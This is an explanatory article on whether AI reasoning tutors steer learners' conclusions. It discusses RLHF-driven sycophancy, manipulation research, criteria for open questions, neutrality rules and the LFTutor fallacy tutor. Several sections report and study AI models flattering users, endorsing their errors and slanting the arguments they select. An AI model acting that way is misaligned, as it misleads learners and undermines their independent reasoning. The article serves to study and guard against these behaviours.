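# Can AI tutors teach argument and reasoning without steering learners' conclusions?

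## What would it mean for a tutor to steer a conclusion?

A reasoning tutor is a system that teaches people to build, test and discuss arguments. Unlike a tutor for algebra or spelling, it often has no answer key, because much of what people argue about has no agreed answer. Many of these tutors now run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and coach learners in writing essays, spotting fallacies and handling disagreements. This coaching can change what learners conclude as well as how well they argue. Much of the research on the effect on conclusions comes from adults talking to general-purpose chatbots, not from pupils using tutors.

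### One essay, four replies

Suppose a sixteen-year-old is drafting an essay in favour of free public transport in her city. She argues that free buses would help poorer families and cut traffic. Her stance, or position on the question, is 7 on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour). Researchers usually measure stance on an agree-disagree scale like this. The student pastes her draft into an AI tutor and asks for comments.

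The tutor might praise the essay as persuasive and well organized. This praise contains no claim about buses, but it may leave the student more confident in an argument that never mentions cost. Work from 2025 by Rathje and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues found that sycophantic (over-agreeable) models raise users' confidence, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) builds on that work.

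Or the tutor might counter that the money replacing the fares could instead pay for more frequent buses, which might help poorer families more. If she accepts the point, her 7 may drop to a 5.

A pointed question could have the same effect. "Who would pay for the lost fares?" is a critical question, which probes a possible weak point in an argument, such as missing evidence or an unstated assumption. Teaching by asking learners to clarify, support and test their own claims is called Socratic questioning. A tutor who asks about fares asserts nothing, but the question turns her attention to cost. Asking who cannot afford the bus today would have turned it to a reason for the proposal.

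Finally, the tutor might give her a list of considerations: cost, passenger numbers, crowding, air quality, and fairness to taxpayers who live far from a bus stop. Even if the list is balanced, thirty essays may end up weighing the same five things if her classmates get it too. This loss of variety in conclusions, arguments or wording among people who use the same system is called homogenization. A list can also favor one side, and *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of the ways AI tutors can harm learning, includes selectively framed accounts among its risks. It also includes overtrust, where learners treat the tutor as an unquestionable source of truth. Overtrust would give any of the four replies more influence than its content deserves.

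### How training shapes the reply

A language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time, using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first pre-train a base model on billions or trillions of examples to give it broad knowledge, then refine it in post-training. One common post-training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards outputs that people prefer and penalizes outputs that they do not. For mathematics and code, developers can instead reward correct answers. They cannot automatically check whether an essay on bus fares received the right amount of criticism, so human preference probably counts for more for that kind of task.

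Preference is an imperfect guide to good criticism. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out step by step how training on it can make a model more agreeable. Human raters first compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each reply a score r that predicts those choices. In the widely used Bradley-Terry form, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

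1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

so equal scores mean a coin toss and a large gap means a near-certain choice. Finally the developer tunes the language model to earn high scores without straying too far from the base model. In the idealized case, the tuned model's probability of giving a reply is proportional to

(base model's probability of that reply) × e^(β × r),

where β stands for the strength of the tuning.

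Suppose the base model endorses a learner's mistaken claim in half of its replies, and every endorsing reply scores one point more than every correcting reply. With β at 1, the tuned model endorses the mistake 73% of the time, and with β at 2, 88%. If the base model had endorsed it only 1% of the time, tuning at β = 1 would raise that to under 3%. This kind of training therefore adds the most percentage points when the base model often endorses the mistake but also often corrects it.

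The bias that Shapira and colleagues describe favours whatever stance the user has signalled, rather than a particular side of a debate. The same reward model can therefore push a tutor towards agreeing with both supporters and opponents of free buses, depending on who it is talking to.

To test how often reward models favor replies that endorse a user's error, researchers took factual quiz questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge, and generated 128 replies to each prompt, half endorsing the error and half correcting it. Publicly available reward models then scored the replies. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the endorsing replies had the higher average score. Selecting high-scoring replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on prompts where the correcting replies scored higher. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy. The experiment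 involved no learners or contested policies, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how often tutors flatter.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since people may reward agreement with their own beliefs. A pupil who gives a thumbs-up to comments on her own essay would be in that position.

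Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound criticism. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), which concerns tutors in subjects such as physics and economics, does not count a reply as sycophantic merely because it is warm, cautious or deferential. The tutor must endorse or blur an error it ought to correct, after the student has pressed it to agree. The paper's formal definition covers only agreement with false beliefs, which is too narrow for an essay on transport policy. By the wider definition used here, a tutor that praises the bus essay's opening and then points out the missing costs is being tactful, but one that offers the praise in place of the criticism is being sycophantic.

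### Influence, teaching and steering

Influence is any change in a learner's stance that the tutor causes, good or bad. Suppose the pupil moves from 7 to 5 because she thinks over the counterargument about more frequent buses and decides that the trade-off is real. The tutor has both influenced her and taught her something. A tutor that never changed anyone's mind would be a poor teacher of reasoning, since people who reason well sometimes find they were wrong.

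Steering is influence whose direction comes from the tutor's choices rather than from reasons the learner has weighed. It overlaps with manipulation, which philosophers typically distinguish from both coercion and rational persuasion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) say that rational persuasion offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, has transparent goals, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation, in their account, deliberately bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Steering is broader because it requires no intention. A model may lean towards one side of a question because of its training data, without anyone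 having planned it.

A tutor can also steer a pupil with good reasons. Suppose the tutor gives the pupil three sound arguments against free buses and omits three equally sound arguments in favour. She weighs everything she has heard and moves to 4. If she had heard the other three, she would have moved to 9. Her reasoning would be sound in either case, but the tutor's choice of arguments would determine her conclusion.

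OpenAI and Anthropic both address steering in the rules they publish for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids steering users in pursuit of the model's own agenda. Its examples include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" and refusing to discuss controversial topics. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models permits changing people's beliefs through evidence, demonstrations, well-reasoned arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest. It rules out selective emphasis that creates a false impression. Both documents cover general assistants and describe how the companies want their models to behave, so they are not evidence of how the models do behave.

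Every reply leaves something out, and a tutor with room for one objection has to pick one, so whether a tutor steers will rarely be clear from a single conversation but may be clear from many. A tutor that raises cost with supporters of free buses and poverty with opponents is testing each learner's weak points, but one that raises cost with everybody is pushing them all the same way, even if each remark looks fair on its own. The pattern also matters, according to Anthropic, because one model talks with a great many people at once, so a slight nudge from it can affect society far more than the same nudge from one person.

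A tutor can steer a conclusion even if it gives only process feedback, which addresses how a conclusion is argued for and not whether it is true, such as "your second paragraph gives no evidence that traffic would fall". If the tutor demanded such evidence from only one side, it would still steer learners toward the other.

How much steering matters depends on whether the question is settled or contested. A question is settled if the evidence leaves only one defensible answer, and pushing learners towards that answer is ordinary teaching. Pushing them towards one answer needs some justification if the question is contested, meaning that informed people reasonably disagree about it. People also disagree about which questions are settled.

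### Influence compared with what?

The pupil began at 7 and finished at 6. The tutor may have caused the change, or the pupil may have noticed the gap about cost while rereading her draft. Saying that the tutor influenced her means that she would have finished at a different number without the tutor, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers address this problem by randomly assigning similar people to different conditions and comparing the groups.

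What a result means depends on the comparison group. If those pupils do nothing, the measured effect combines the tutor's contribution with the effect of spending half an hour on the subject. If they spend the same half hour writing alone, the effect of the time spent is removed. A comparison with a human teacher is more practical, because it tests whether the AI moves pupils further, or in another direction, than the person whose work it might take over. Equal effects would not prove the AI neutral, since teachers can steer too.

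Published experiments have used different baselines. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026), an experiment in which students worked on climate change, included a group that carried out an inquiry without AI. Without that group, a benefit of the inquiry method could have been mistaken for a benefit of the AI. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had its control group chat with the same language models about travel, which separates the effect of discussing a policy from the effect of talking to a chatbot.

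Akbulut and colleagues compared conversations with Gemini 3 Pro to static information cards in a study of 10,101 crowd workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Both the cards and the model favoured one option, the model because it was instructed to, so the comparison shows what a slanted conversation adds to slanted reading but not what a balanced tutor would do. They measured success by the change in people's beliefs and behaviour, which, as they acknowledge, combines honest persuasion with manipulation. Counting manipulative tactics in the transcripts would not have been a substitute, because the frequency of such tactics did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed.

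### Four learners, three tutors

Even with a good comparison group, a researcher can miss steering by measuring the wrong statistic. Suppose four imaginary learners start with stances of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on free buses. Their mean stance is 5, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the stances spread around the mean, is 2.24. The table gives their stances after a session with each of three imaginary tutors.

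| | Four stances | Mean | Standard deviation | Average distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tutoring | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 2.24 | – |
| Persuasive tutor | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | 2.24 | 1 |
| Sycophantic tutor | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 5 | 3.16 | 1 |
| Homogenizing tutor | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 5 | 1.12 | 1 |

Learners move the same average distance, one point, in all three cases. The persuasive tutor shifts everyone towards free buses. The sycophantic tutor confirms each learner's leaning, so supporters and opponents move further apart and the mean stays the same. The homogenizing tutor brings learners closer together, around 5. An evaluator who checks only the mean stance will detect the persuasive tutor but miss the other two, while one who checks only the standard deviation will do the reverse. Checking both can still fail. If the learners finished at 8, 6, 4 and 2, neither figure would change even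 though every learner had switched sides, so evaluators need each learner's stance before and after.

The homogenizing tutor in the table also moderates learners' stances, meaning that it moves them towards the middle of the scale from either side. The two effects often occur together, but a tutor that moved all four learners to 9 would homogenize them without moderating them. Learners could also keep their original stances but all defend them with the same three points, and a stance scale would not measure this loss of variety in their arguments.

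A comparison group also changes how to read the table. If four similar learners who wrote alone went from 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5, then half of the persuasive tutor's one-point shift would have happened anyway. We also can't tell from the numbers whether a tutor taught or steered. Learners may settle near 5 because each encountered a good argument for the other side, or because the tutor rewarded them for not taking a side.

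Something like the sycophantic row has appeared in real data, on a much smaller scale. In an experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, 4,088 American adults rated policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after talking with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Among those who discussed the proposals, the standard deviation of opinion rose by 0.11 on questions of US politics and by 0.10 on questions about chatbots. It had fallen by 0.13 in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced briefings, talked in small groups and questioned experts. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the contrast, since a chatbot is more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this. The rise was statistically significant, but its difference from the change in a group that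 chatted about travel was not (p = 0.07), so the policy discussions may account for only part of the extra spread, or none of it.

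## Which conclusions should a tutor leave open?

A tutor that leads every learner to the same answer is teaching them if the question is settled but may be steering them if it is contested, so someone has to decide which questions are settled. Philosophers of education argued about how human teachers should decide this decades before chatbots existed, and most of their arguments also apply to AI tutors.

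### The neutral chairman

One early answer was that teachers should keep their opinions out of the discussion. Lawrence Stenhouse's Humanities Curriculum Project, which ran in England and Wales from 1967 to 1972, had teachers chair discussions among adolescents on subjects such as war, poverty and relations between the sexes. According to MacDonald (1975), in *Safari Profiles*, these "neutral chairmen" were to protect differences of opinion rather than seek consensus or promote their own views. They were still responsible for the quality of the discussion, and could introduce new evidence, ask pupils to interpret it, and keep the group from agreeing too early.

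Critics on the left called the project "bourgeois indoctrination", critics on the right called it a "dangerous revolution", and academics accused it of ethical relativism. MacDonald, who worked on the evaluation, reports that results for individual schools, teachers and pupils ranged from dismal failure to spectacular success. Tests suggested that pupils gained in language skills and self-esteem if their teachers were trained, but he calls the testing seriously flawed.

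Stenhouse's chairmen did not share their own conclusions, but the project team chose the evidence, which came in published packs on each theme. An AI tutor would usually both chair the discussion and supply the evidence, so it could still steer learners through what it selects even if it withheld its own view.

The philosopher Mary Warnock, who had written about the subject in *The Neutral Teacher* (1975), took the other side. In 1977 she wrote that a teacher's first duty is to teach what is known, which means telling pupils how things are. She argued that a teacher cannot consistently add at the same time that things may be otherwise, and that a school that taught everything this way would teach only philosophy. This is a good objection to a tutor that says "some people think so" to a pupil who asks whether smoking causes cancer. It gives less guidance on free buses, where people can agree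 on the known facts and still disagree about what to do.

### Three tests for an open question

The simplest test for whether to leave a question open is whether people disagree about it. Charles Bailey proposed this "behavioural criterion" in 1971. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, objects that it would allow a class to debate whether the Holocaust happened, because Holocaust deniers exist. Eighth-graders in California received such an assignment in 2014.

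In 1981, Robert Dearden proposed instead that a question is open only if people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason. By "reason" he meant the public knowledge, critical standards and methods of checking that people have developed by a given time. An open question can therefore close, as many about the far side of the Moon have.

Michael Hand named this test the epistemic criterion and gave two arguments for it. Tillson (2017) disputes both in *When to teach for belief*. Hand first argues that a teacher who stays neutral when the evidence is decisive gives pupils the impression that evidence doesn't decide what to believe. Tillson, following two earlier critics, replies that a mathematics teacher who withholds an answer gives no such impression, since pupils understand that they are meant to find it. Hand also argues that when the evidence leaves a question undecided,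 a teacher can persuade pupils of an answer only by non-rational means, which amounts to indoctrination. Tillson points out that evidence can make a belief reasonable without making the opposite belief unreasonable, so a teacher could pass on the belief using honest arguments. The tutor in the previous section, which gave three sound arguments against free buses and left out three in favour, could do the same.

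Tillson still accepts the criterion for what he calls momentous propositions, where being wrong or uninformed could leave someone much worse off. He imagines a smoker with lung cancer whose doctor always knew that smoking causes cancer but never mentioned it because the patient never asked. Most people would think the doctor had done wrong. Tillson concludes that teachers must teach such facts as true and must correct pupils who deny them. He would have teachers rely on expert consensus, because few of them have tested the claims themselves. A language model has not tested them either. Hand also still defends the criterion, most recently in *Revisited* (2025), against what he calls the "value worry".

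Hand holds that teachers direct pupils to a conclusion when they intend to persuade them of it. Tillson finds this unhelpful in practice, because two teachers could behave identically and differ only in their intentions. He would look at what teachers do, such as which answers they mark wrong, whose comments they nod at, and whose they challenge. Tillson's test is easier to apply to an AI tutor, because we can count how often a language model demands evidence from each side without having to work out what it intends.

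The third test is the politically authentic criterion in *Excerpts from The Political Classroom*, by Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who studied American high schools. A political question is open if it has traction in public decision-making, for example on ballots, in courts, in legislatures or in party platforms. The purpose is to prepare pupils for the arguments they will meet as citizens. Unlike Bailey's test, this one excludes a view that has believers but no political presence.

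### Vaccine safety, abortion and a tax rate

The three tests give the same result for many questions, so the useful cases are those where the results differ. The table applies the tests to three questions: whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, whether abortion should be legal, and whether a government should raise its top rate of income tax.

| Test | MMR and autism | Legality of abortion | Top tax rate |
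|---|---|---|---|
| People disagree (Bailey) | Open | Open | Open |
| Opposing views are within reason (Dearden, Hand) | Settled: no | Open, unless one side's view is contrary to reason | Open |
| The question is live in politics (Hess and McAvoy) | Open if politicians take it up | Open | Open |

The vaccine case is a strong objection to Bailey's test. Large studies have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but many people believe there is one, so a tutor following his test would present both sides. The claim is also momentous in Tillson's sense, since a pupil who believes it may one day leave a child unprotected against measles.

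Hess and McAvoy's test is vulnerable here as well, because vaccine safety has become a political issue. They also make a second distinction that helps. In GBH's *Politics in the Classroom* (2015), Hess says that whether the climate is changing is settled and teachers should not have pupils debate it, but that what to do about it is open. By the same reasoning, a tutor would treat the safety of the MMR vaccine as settled and compulsory vaccination as open. This answer, however, depends on the evidence rather than on political traction. Bezalel, in *Of Conspiracy and Controversy*, similarly argues that the behavioural and political tests both fail for conspiracy theories, and that teachers need the epistemic criterion, though it is not enough alone.

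The tax rate is an open question under all three tests, but for different reasons. If every party and nearly every voter came to support the present rate, the question would no longer be open under Bailey's test or Hess and McAvoy's. It would stay open under Dearden's, since agreement wouldn't show that a higher rate was unreasonable. Part of the question does have better and worse answers. If a pupil writes that doubling the rate must double the revenue, a tutor can, without taking a side on the tax, point out that people might earn or declare less.

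Abortion is the hardest of the three for the epistemic criterion. Bertucio argues that the criterion works only if people share standards for judging reasons, and that they lack such standards for many moral questions. Opponents start from different premises, and each side may regard its own answer as known. Dearden himself conceded that serious people can disagree about whether a question is open. Hand is more optimistic, and observes that conscientious people have reached rational agreement on important questions in most areas of life. Bertucio doubts that they can do so on abortion, and predicts that the majority of educators, or the loudest, will decide what counts as open. If he is right, a company that makes an AI tutor would decide this for every school that uses it.

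Some moral questions look settled, such as whether one race is superior to another, and Hand thinks teachers may direct pupils to the answers. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry*, a 2020 reply to Hand, accepts that teachers can pass on moral beliefs without indoctrinating pupils, but argues that indoctrination remains a risk in many realistic classrooms.

A tutor can reduce the problem by separating the factual parts of a question from the rest. In a discussion of abortion, it should correct a pupil who is wrong about what the law currently allows or how a medical procedure works. It cannot look up whether a fetus has a right to life, but it can help a pupil argue for either answer. This will not satisfy someone who believes that one of those answers is plainly wrong.

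### Should the tutor give its own view?

A teacher can say what she thinks and still leave a question open, if she treats other answers as reasonable. Hess and McAvoy collected evidence on what happens when teachers do this. Between 2005 and 2009, they followed 1,001 students, most aged 17 or 18, in three American states. The study did not involve AI. The teachers were evenly divided on whether sharing their views was appropriate.

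Hess and McAvoy found no evidence that classes moved towards their teacher's ideology. Hess told the education magazine Kappan in 2017 that the quality of discussion was unrelated to whether teachers shared their views. Students distinguished between teachers who shared an opinion and those who pushed it, and they disliked being pushed. About 77% of students thought hearing the teacher's view would not make them adopt it, though 41% suspected it would change other students' minds.

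The 23% of students who thought they would probably move towards the teacher's view were more likely to come from poorer families and to know little about politics. Hess also reports some evidence that students from poorer families took less part in discussion when teachers shared their views. When teachers kept their views private, students liked having to "think more" for themselves. These findings are based partly on what students expected and reported, and students may defer more or less to a machine than to a teacher who grades them. Still, they suggest that an AI tutor could share an opinion harmlessly with most learners while influencing the least confident.

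As a young teacher, Hess wanted students to arrive at a discussion knowing what they thought. She later stopped asking for a show of hands at the start, because people find it hard to change their minds after taking a public position. A chat with an AI tutor is more private than a classroom, but learners may still feel committed to a position if the tutor opens by asking for it.

### What should count as success?

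Even when a tutor leaves a question open, its designers have to decide what the conversation should achieve. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this "the goal problem". Existing tools, they argue, pursue different aims. Some try to moderate people's stances. Others look for common ground, such as the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a whole group can endorse. Artificial moral advisors help people reason better from their own principles. The group's own prototype, CONSIDER, has a user discuss a divisive moral issue with an AI that takes the opposing side. It aims to clarify users' values by having them face a coherent opposing view.

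A student might rate her support for legal abortion at 9 out of 10. A tool built to moderate opinions succeeds if a conversation lowers her rating to 6. CONSIDER succeeds if she can now explain which of her values conflicts with her opponents' and why she ranks it higher, even if her rating stays at 9 and the moderating tool would therefore have failed. A tool that seeks common ground might ignore her rating and ask whether she and an opponent can both accept a statement about support for pregnant women. An advisor might point out that her view on abortion conflicts with something she said about medical ethics, and let her choose which to revise. Developers who train or select a tutor for one of these results will get more of it, but may get less of the others.

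Hohnen-Ford and colleagues give several reasons not to treat a move to the midpoint as success. A person who goes from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale may have reconsidered, but may also have been tired or have deferred to a chatbot that sounded authoritative, and the score would be the same in each case. Moderate opinions also don't guarantee better relations, since people whose views differ only slightly can still be hostile to each other. And on some moral questions the two sides have no principled middle position, because each side's view follows from a coherent set of values.

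They replace moderation with three reasons for taking opposing views seriously, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill gave in *On Liberty*. The opposing view may be right. If it is wrong, it may still contain part of the truth. If it is wholly wrong, arguing with it helps people understand their own view, which would otherwise become a "dead dogma" held out of habit. A person can gain in any of these ways without becoming more moderate. She could even become more extreme for good reasons, if the argument shows her that the objections to her view are weaker than she thought.

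Mill's argument is a good case against making moderation the goal, but a tutor built on it would not be neutral. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues acknowledge that CONSIDER rests on liberal ideas about individual autonomy and open debate, which may suit some communities poorly. CONSIDER also assesses how far users acknowledged uncertainty, which could reward hedging, much like a scale that rewards moving to the middle. Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026, but no experiment has yet shown that it helps users clarify their values.

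Another objection is that some theses don't deserve a second side. Cullen and DiBella's post on a philosophy blog, *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement*, introduced Sway, a platform that pairs students who disagree and adds an AI guide to their chat. In the comments, the philosopher Patrick Lin asked why anyone should work towards mutual understanding on, say, the thesis that a certain group is sub-human, and what would happen to a student from that group who had to debate it. He suggested that a human instructor should choose the topics, and Cullen replied that Sway already works this way.

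This reply is adequate for Sway, but a pupil can bring any thesis to a general chatbot. Mill's third reason still applies to bad theses, because a pupil may understand why the MMR claim is false much better after seeing the best argument for it fail. The tutor therefore has a reason to examine the argument, but doesn't have to present the question as open.

### Neutrality by degrees

Even on an open question, a tutor cannot be completely neutral. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) argues that true political neutrality is impossible, because a reply that looks neutral to one person looks biased to another, and moderate opinions are political positions too. Developers' choices about a model's training data and how it should respond can also introduce bias. The brief adopts the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and sorts eight techniques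 for approximating it into three levels.

The output level concerns individual replies. A tutor asked about the top tax rate might set out the main reasonable positions instead of recommending one. The system level concerns how a whole AI system behaves. A developer could require the tutor to demand as much evidence from supporters of a tax rise as from opponents. The ecosystem level covers all the systems people can use. Several tutors with different leanings might expose a population to more views than one carefully balanced tutor, though a pupil whose school has bought only one of the several would not benefit.

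The levels can conflict. A tutor could balance every reply and still choose topics that favor one party, and a tutor that balanced both sides of every question would treat the MMR claim as open. Stanford HAI also tested replies from ten models and found more political bias overall in the open-source ones, but the brief says researchers still need to find out which techniques are feasible and which ones users value.

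### Laws and published rules

Schools in England already have a legal duty of balance. According to the Department for Education's *Political impartiality in schools*, they must prohibit the promotion of partisan political views and should take steps to ensure a balanced presentation of opposing views when pupils encounter political issues. Both requirements apply to independent and state schools. The guidance is non-statutory, as a minister told the UK Parliament in 2022, but the duties it explains are law. For state-maintained schools, they come from sections 406 and 407 of the *Education Act 1996*.

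Section 406, headed *Political indoctrination*, places the duty on the local authority, the governing body and the head teacher, and applies to the teaching of any subject. It doesn't mention companies that supply teaching materials, so if an AI tutor favoured one side of the tax debate during a lesson, the school would be responsible. The duty of balance concerns political issues, so it applies more clearly to a tax rate than to the medical question of whether a vaccine causes autism.

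The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards for suppliers of AI products to English schools and colleges. The department first published the standards in January 2025, and on 19 January 2026 it added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. The manipulation section comes closest to addressing steering. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, welcomed the additions but suspected that many of the tools schools were using or trying out would fall short.

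President Trump's July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" told US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order governs federal purchasing, so it doesn't directly bind school districts or companies that sell AI tutors to parents. It could still affect them if developers comply by changing the models that all their customers use.

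The developers' rules apply to more tutors, because many tutors run on a few companies' models. Anthropic's constitution comes close to Dearden's criterion. It calls for balance and reticence on questions where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, the model should say so plainly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* calls for describing significant views fairly and indicating how well the evidence supports each. Under either set of rules, a tutor should tell a pupil that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism, and should set out several views on what the tax rate should be. These are defaults, however, and Anthropic lets businesses that build on its models change some of them. A company could have good reason to do so, for instance to build a debating coach that argues only one side.

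## How do reasoning tutors work, and do learners improve?

Computer tutors taught some subjects well long before language models. In 2011 the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn reviewed experiments on human and computer tutoring, mostly in science and mathematics. He compared them by effect size, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. Human tutors raised scores by 0.79 standard deviations compared with no tutoring, which puts the average tutored student ahead of about 79% of untutored ones. Programs that checked every step of a student's working raised scores almost as much, by 0.76, while programs that checked only the final answer raised them by 0.31.

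Courses in reasoning have smaller measured effects. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Philip Abrami and colleagues found an average effect of 0.30 across 341 effect sizes from experiments on teaching critical thinking. Teaching that included discussion, realistic problems and mentoring tended to work better. The gap between 0.76 and 0.30 may be partly due to the tests used. Abrami and colleagues counted only standardized tests of critical thinking, while many tutoring experiments test exactly what the tutor taught, which tends to produce larger effects.

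A few programs taught argument or scientific reasoning through conversation before the language-model boom. In Operation ARA, a game from the early 2010s, players look for flaws in research reports and discuss them with animated characters. ArgueTutor, a chatbot from 2021, analyses the argument in a student's text and gives feedback. In an experiment with 55 students, those using ArgueTutor wrote more convincing texts than those using a conventional writing tool. The experiment measured the quality of the writing but not whether the students had changed their minds. The two reviews likewise covered test scores but not students' views.

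### Teaching without an answer key

A program can check each step of a student's algebra against a stored solution. If she turns 3x + 5 = 20 into 3x = 25, it can point out the mistake before she builds on it. But no stored solution shows whether the pupil with the bus essay is wrong to write that free buses would cut traffic. That depends on the city, how many drivers would switch, and how large a reduction she thinks is worth paying for, so two good teachers could mark the sentence differently.

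Learning is also harder to measure when there is no answer key. Researchers can count correct equations, but they need people to grade arguments, and graders often disagree.

In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on language-model tutors up to August 2026. They warn that most of it concerns mathematics, programming and other subjects where correctness is easy to define, and that its conclusions may not carry over to open-ended subjects. Large gains in algebra are therefore weak evidence that a tutor can teach people to argue about bus fares.

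### How LFTutor argues with a learner

A tutor doesn't need an answer key to check whether an argument has all its parts. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument starts with three parts. The claim is what the arguer wants others to accept, the grounds are the evidence for it, and the warrant is the assumption that connects the two. The pupil might claim that free buses would help poorer families, on the grounds that these families spend a larger share of their income on fares. Her warrant is that removing a cost helps the people it burdens most, even after the city replaces the lost fares with money from somewhere else. People often leave their warrants unstated, so a weak one is easy to miss.

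*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LFTutor, a tutor built around this model. It teaches people to recognize logical fallacies, which are flawed but persuasive patterns of reasoning. The learner reads a short text, believes its reasoning is sound, and defends it against the tutor. In one example, the text claims that Person A is not a suitable candidate because a friend of his has been involved in scandals. The warrant is that a friend's scandals reflect on the candidate's competence.

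Suppose a learner defends the text by saying that the two men are close, so the friend must have influenced Person A. LFTutor produces its reply in four steps.

1. **Disagreement check.** LFTutor keeps a list of the points on which it and the learner disagree. Her claim about influence is new, so it goes on the list. If she had repeated an old claim with the same examples and assumptions, LFTutor would have skipped the next two steps and asked her for a new argument.
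2. **Intent detection.** The model decides which of four descriptions fit her message: she wants the flaw explained, her claim lacks evidence, she has not connected her evidence to her claim, or her argument is complete but clearly flawed. She has offered no evidence that the friend changed anything Person A did, so the second description fits.
3. **Choice of strategy.** Each description has a matching strategy. LFTutor can explain the flaw, ask for evidence, challenge an assumption or refute the argument. If several apply, it uses the earliest in that order, which follows Toulmin's model from the claim through the grounds to the warrant. Here it asks for evidence.
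4. **Verified reply.** LFTutor writes a reply, perhaps asking for cases in which the friend's actions harmed Person A's performance. Another model checks that the reply follows the chosen strategy, and has LFTutor rephrase it if not.

In the illustration, the learner answers that news reports once described Person A as fit for office, but that his own problems came to light after the friend's scandals. She has now given some evidence, so LFTutor could next challenge her assumption that the friend must have caused the problems because they came to light later.

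### What if the learner is right?

LFTutor assumes from the start that the text is fallacious, and nothing the learner types can change that. It has no strategy for conceding a point, and none of the four descriptions in the second step fits a learner whose argument is complete and sound. Suppose the learner had replied that Person A gave his friend a public post after learning of the scandals. That would be a fair reason to doubt Person A's judgement, and a human teacher might say so and ask whether the original text had made that argument.

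Shi and colleagues chose this design because ordinary chatbots often abandon a correct objection when a user pushes back. The verdict applies only to the argument, so a learner can accept that the argument fails and still oppose Person A for some other reason. For a clear fallacy, then, LFTutor is closer to a tutor with an answer key than to one that discusses contested questions.

However, the texts come from American presidential debates, where people can reasonably disagree about whether a remark is a fallacy or an argument with some steps left unstated. For example, mentioning a candidate's associates might be a smear or a relevant point. The selection could also steer learners if most of the texts came from one party's candidates.

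### Does LFTutor teach anything?

Shi and colleagues first tested LFTutor on simulated students. OpenAI's GPT-4o ran the tutor and also played a student who believed the fallacious text. They compared LFTutor with two simpler tutors that also ran on GPT-4o. One had a basic prompt to convince the student that the text was fallacious, and the other's prompt also listed common problems to avoid. Each tutor held 1,000 conversations, and another language model, QwQ-32B, judged whether the tutor had avoided eight problems. For six of these problems, the table gives the percentage of conversations in which the tutor avoided each one.

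| The tutor… | Basic prompt | Prompt listing problems | LFTutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept its position | 8.7 | 48.1 | 87.9 |
| stayed on the fallacy | 69.3 | 74.0 | 84.6 |
| challenged the student's argument | 54.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| asked for evidence | 11.1 | 95.7 | 96.1 |
| avoided unexplained jargon | 49.2 | 27.6 | 95.0 |
| actively guided the discussion | 4.4 | 41.5 | 43.6 |

A longer prompt was enough to make the model challenge students and ask for evidence, but was much less effective at making it keep its position, which seems to need the extra steps. In a smaller test with 100 texts, Shi and colleagues let LFTutor use several strategies in one reply, and the share of conversations in which it kept its position fell to 61%. When they removed the check on its replies, the share in which it asked for evidence fell to 55%. LFTutor did worse with simulated students who tried to derail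 it, and stayed on the fallacy in only 38% of conversations with those who kept changing the subject.

These are measures of the tutor's behaviour, and Shi and colleagues designed LFTutor to do well on them. A tutor's high score for keeping its position is good only if the position is right. When they inspected the judge's labels by hand, it was at least 80% accurate on every measure. The simulated students are a bigger weakness, because they argued more logically and more repetitively than real people.

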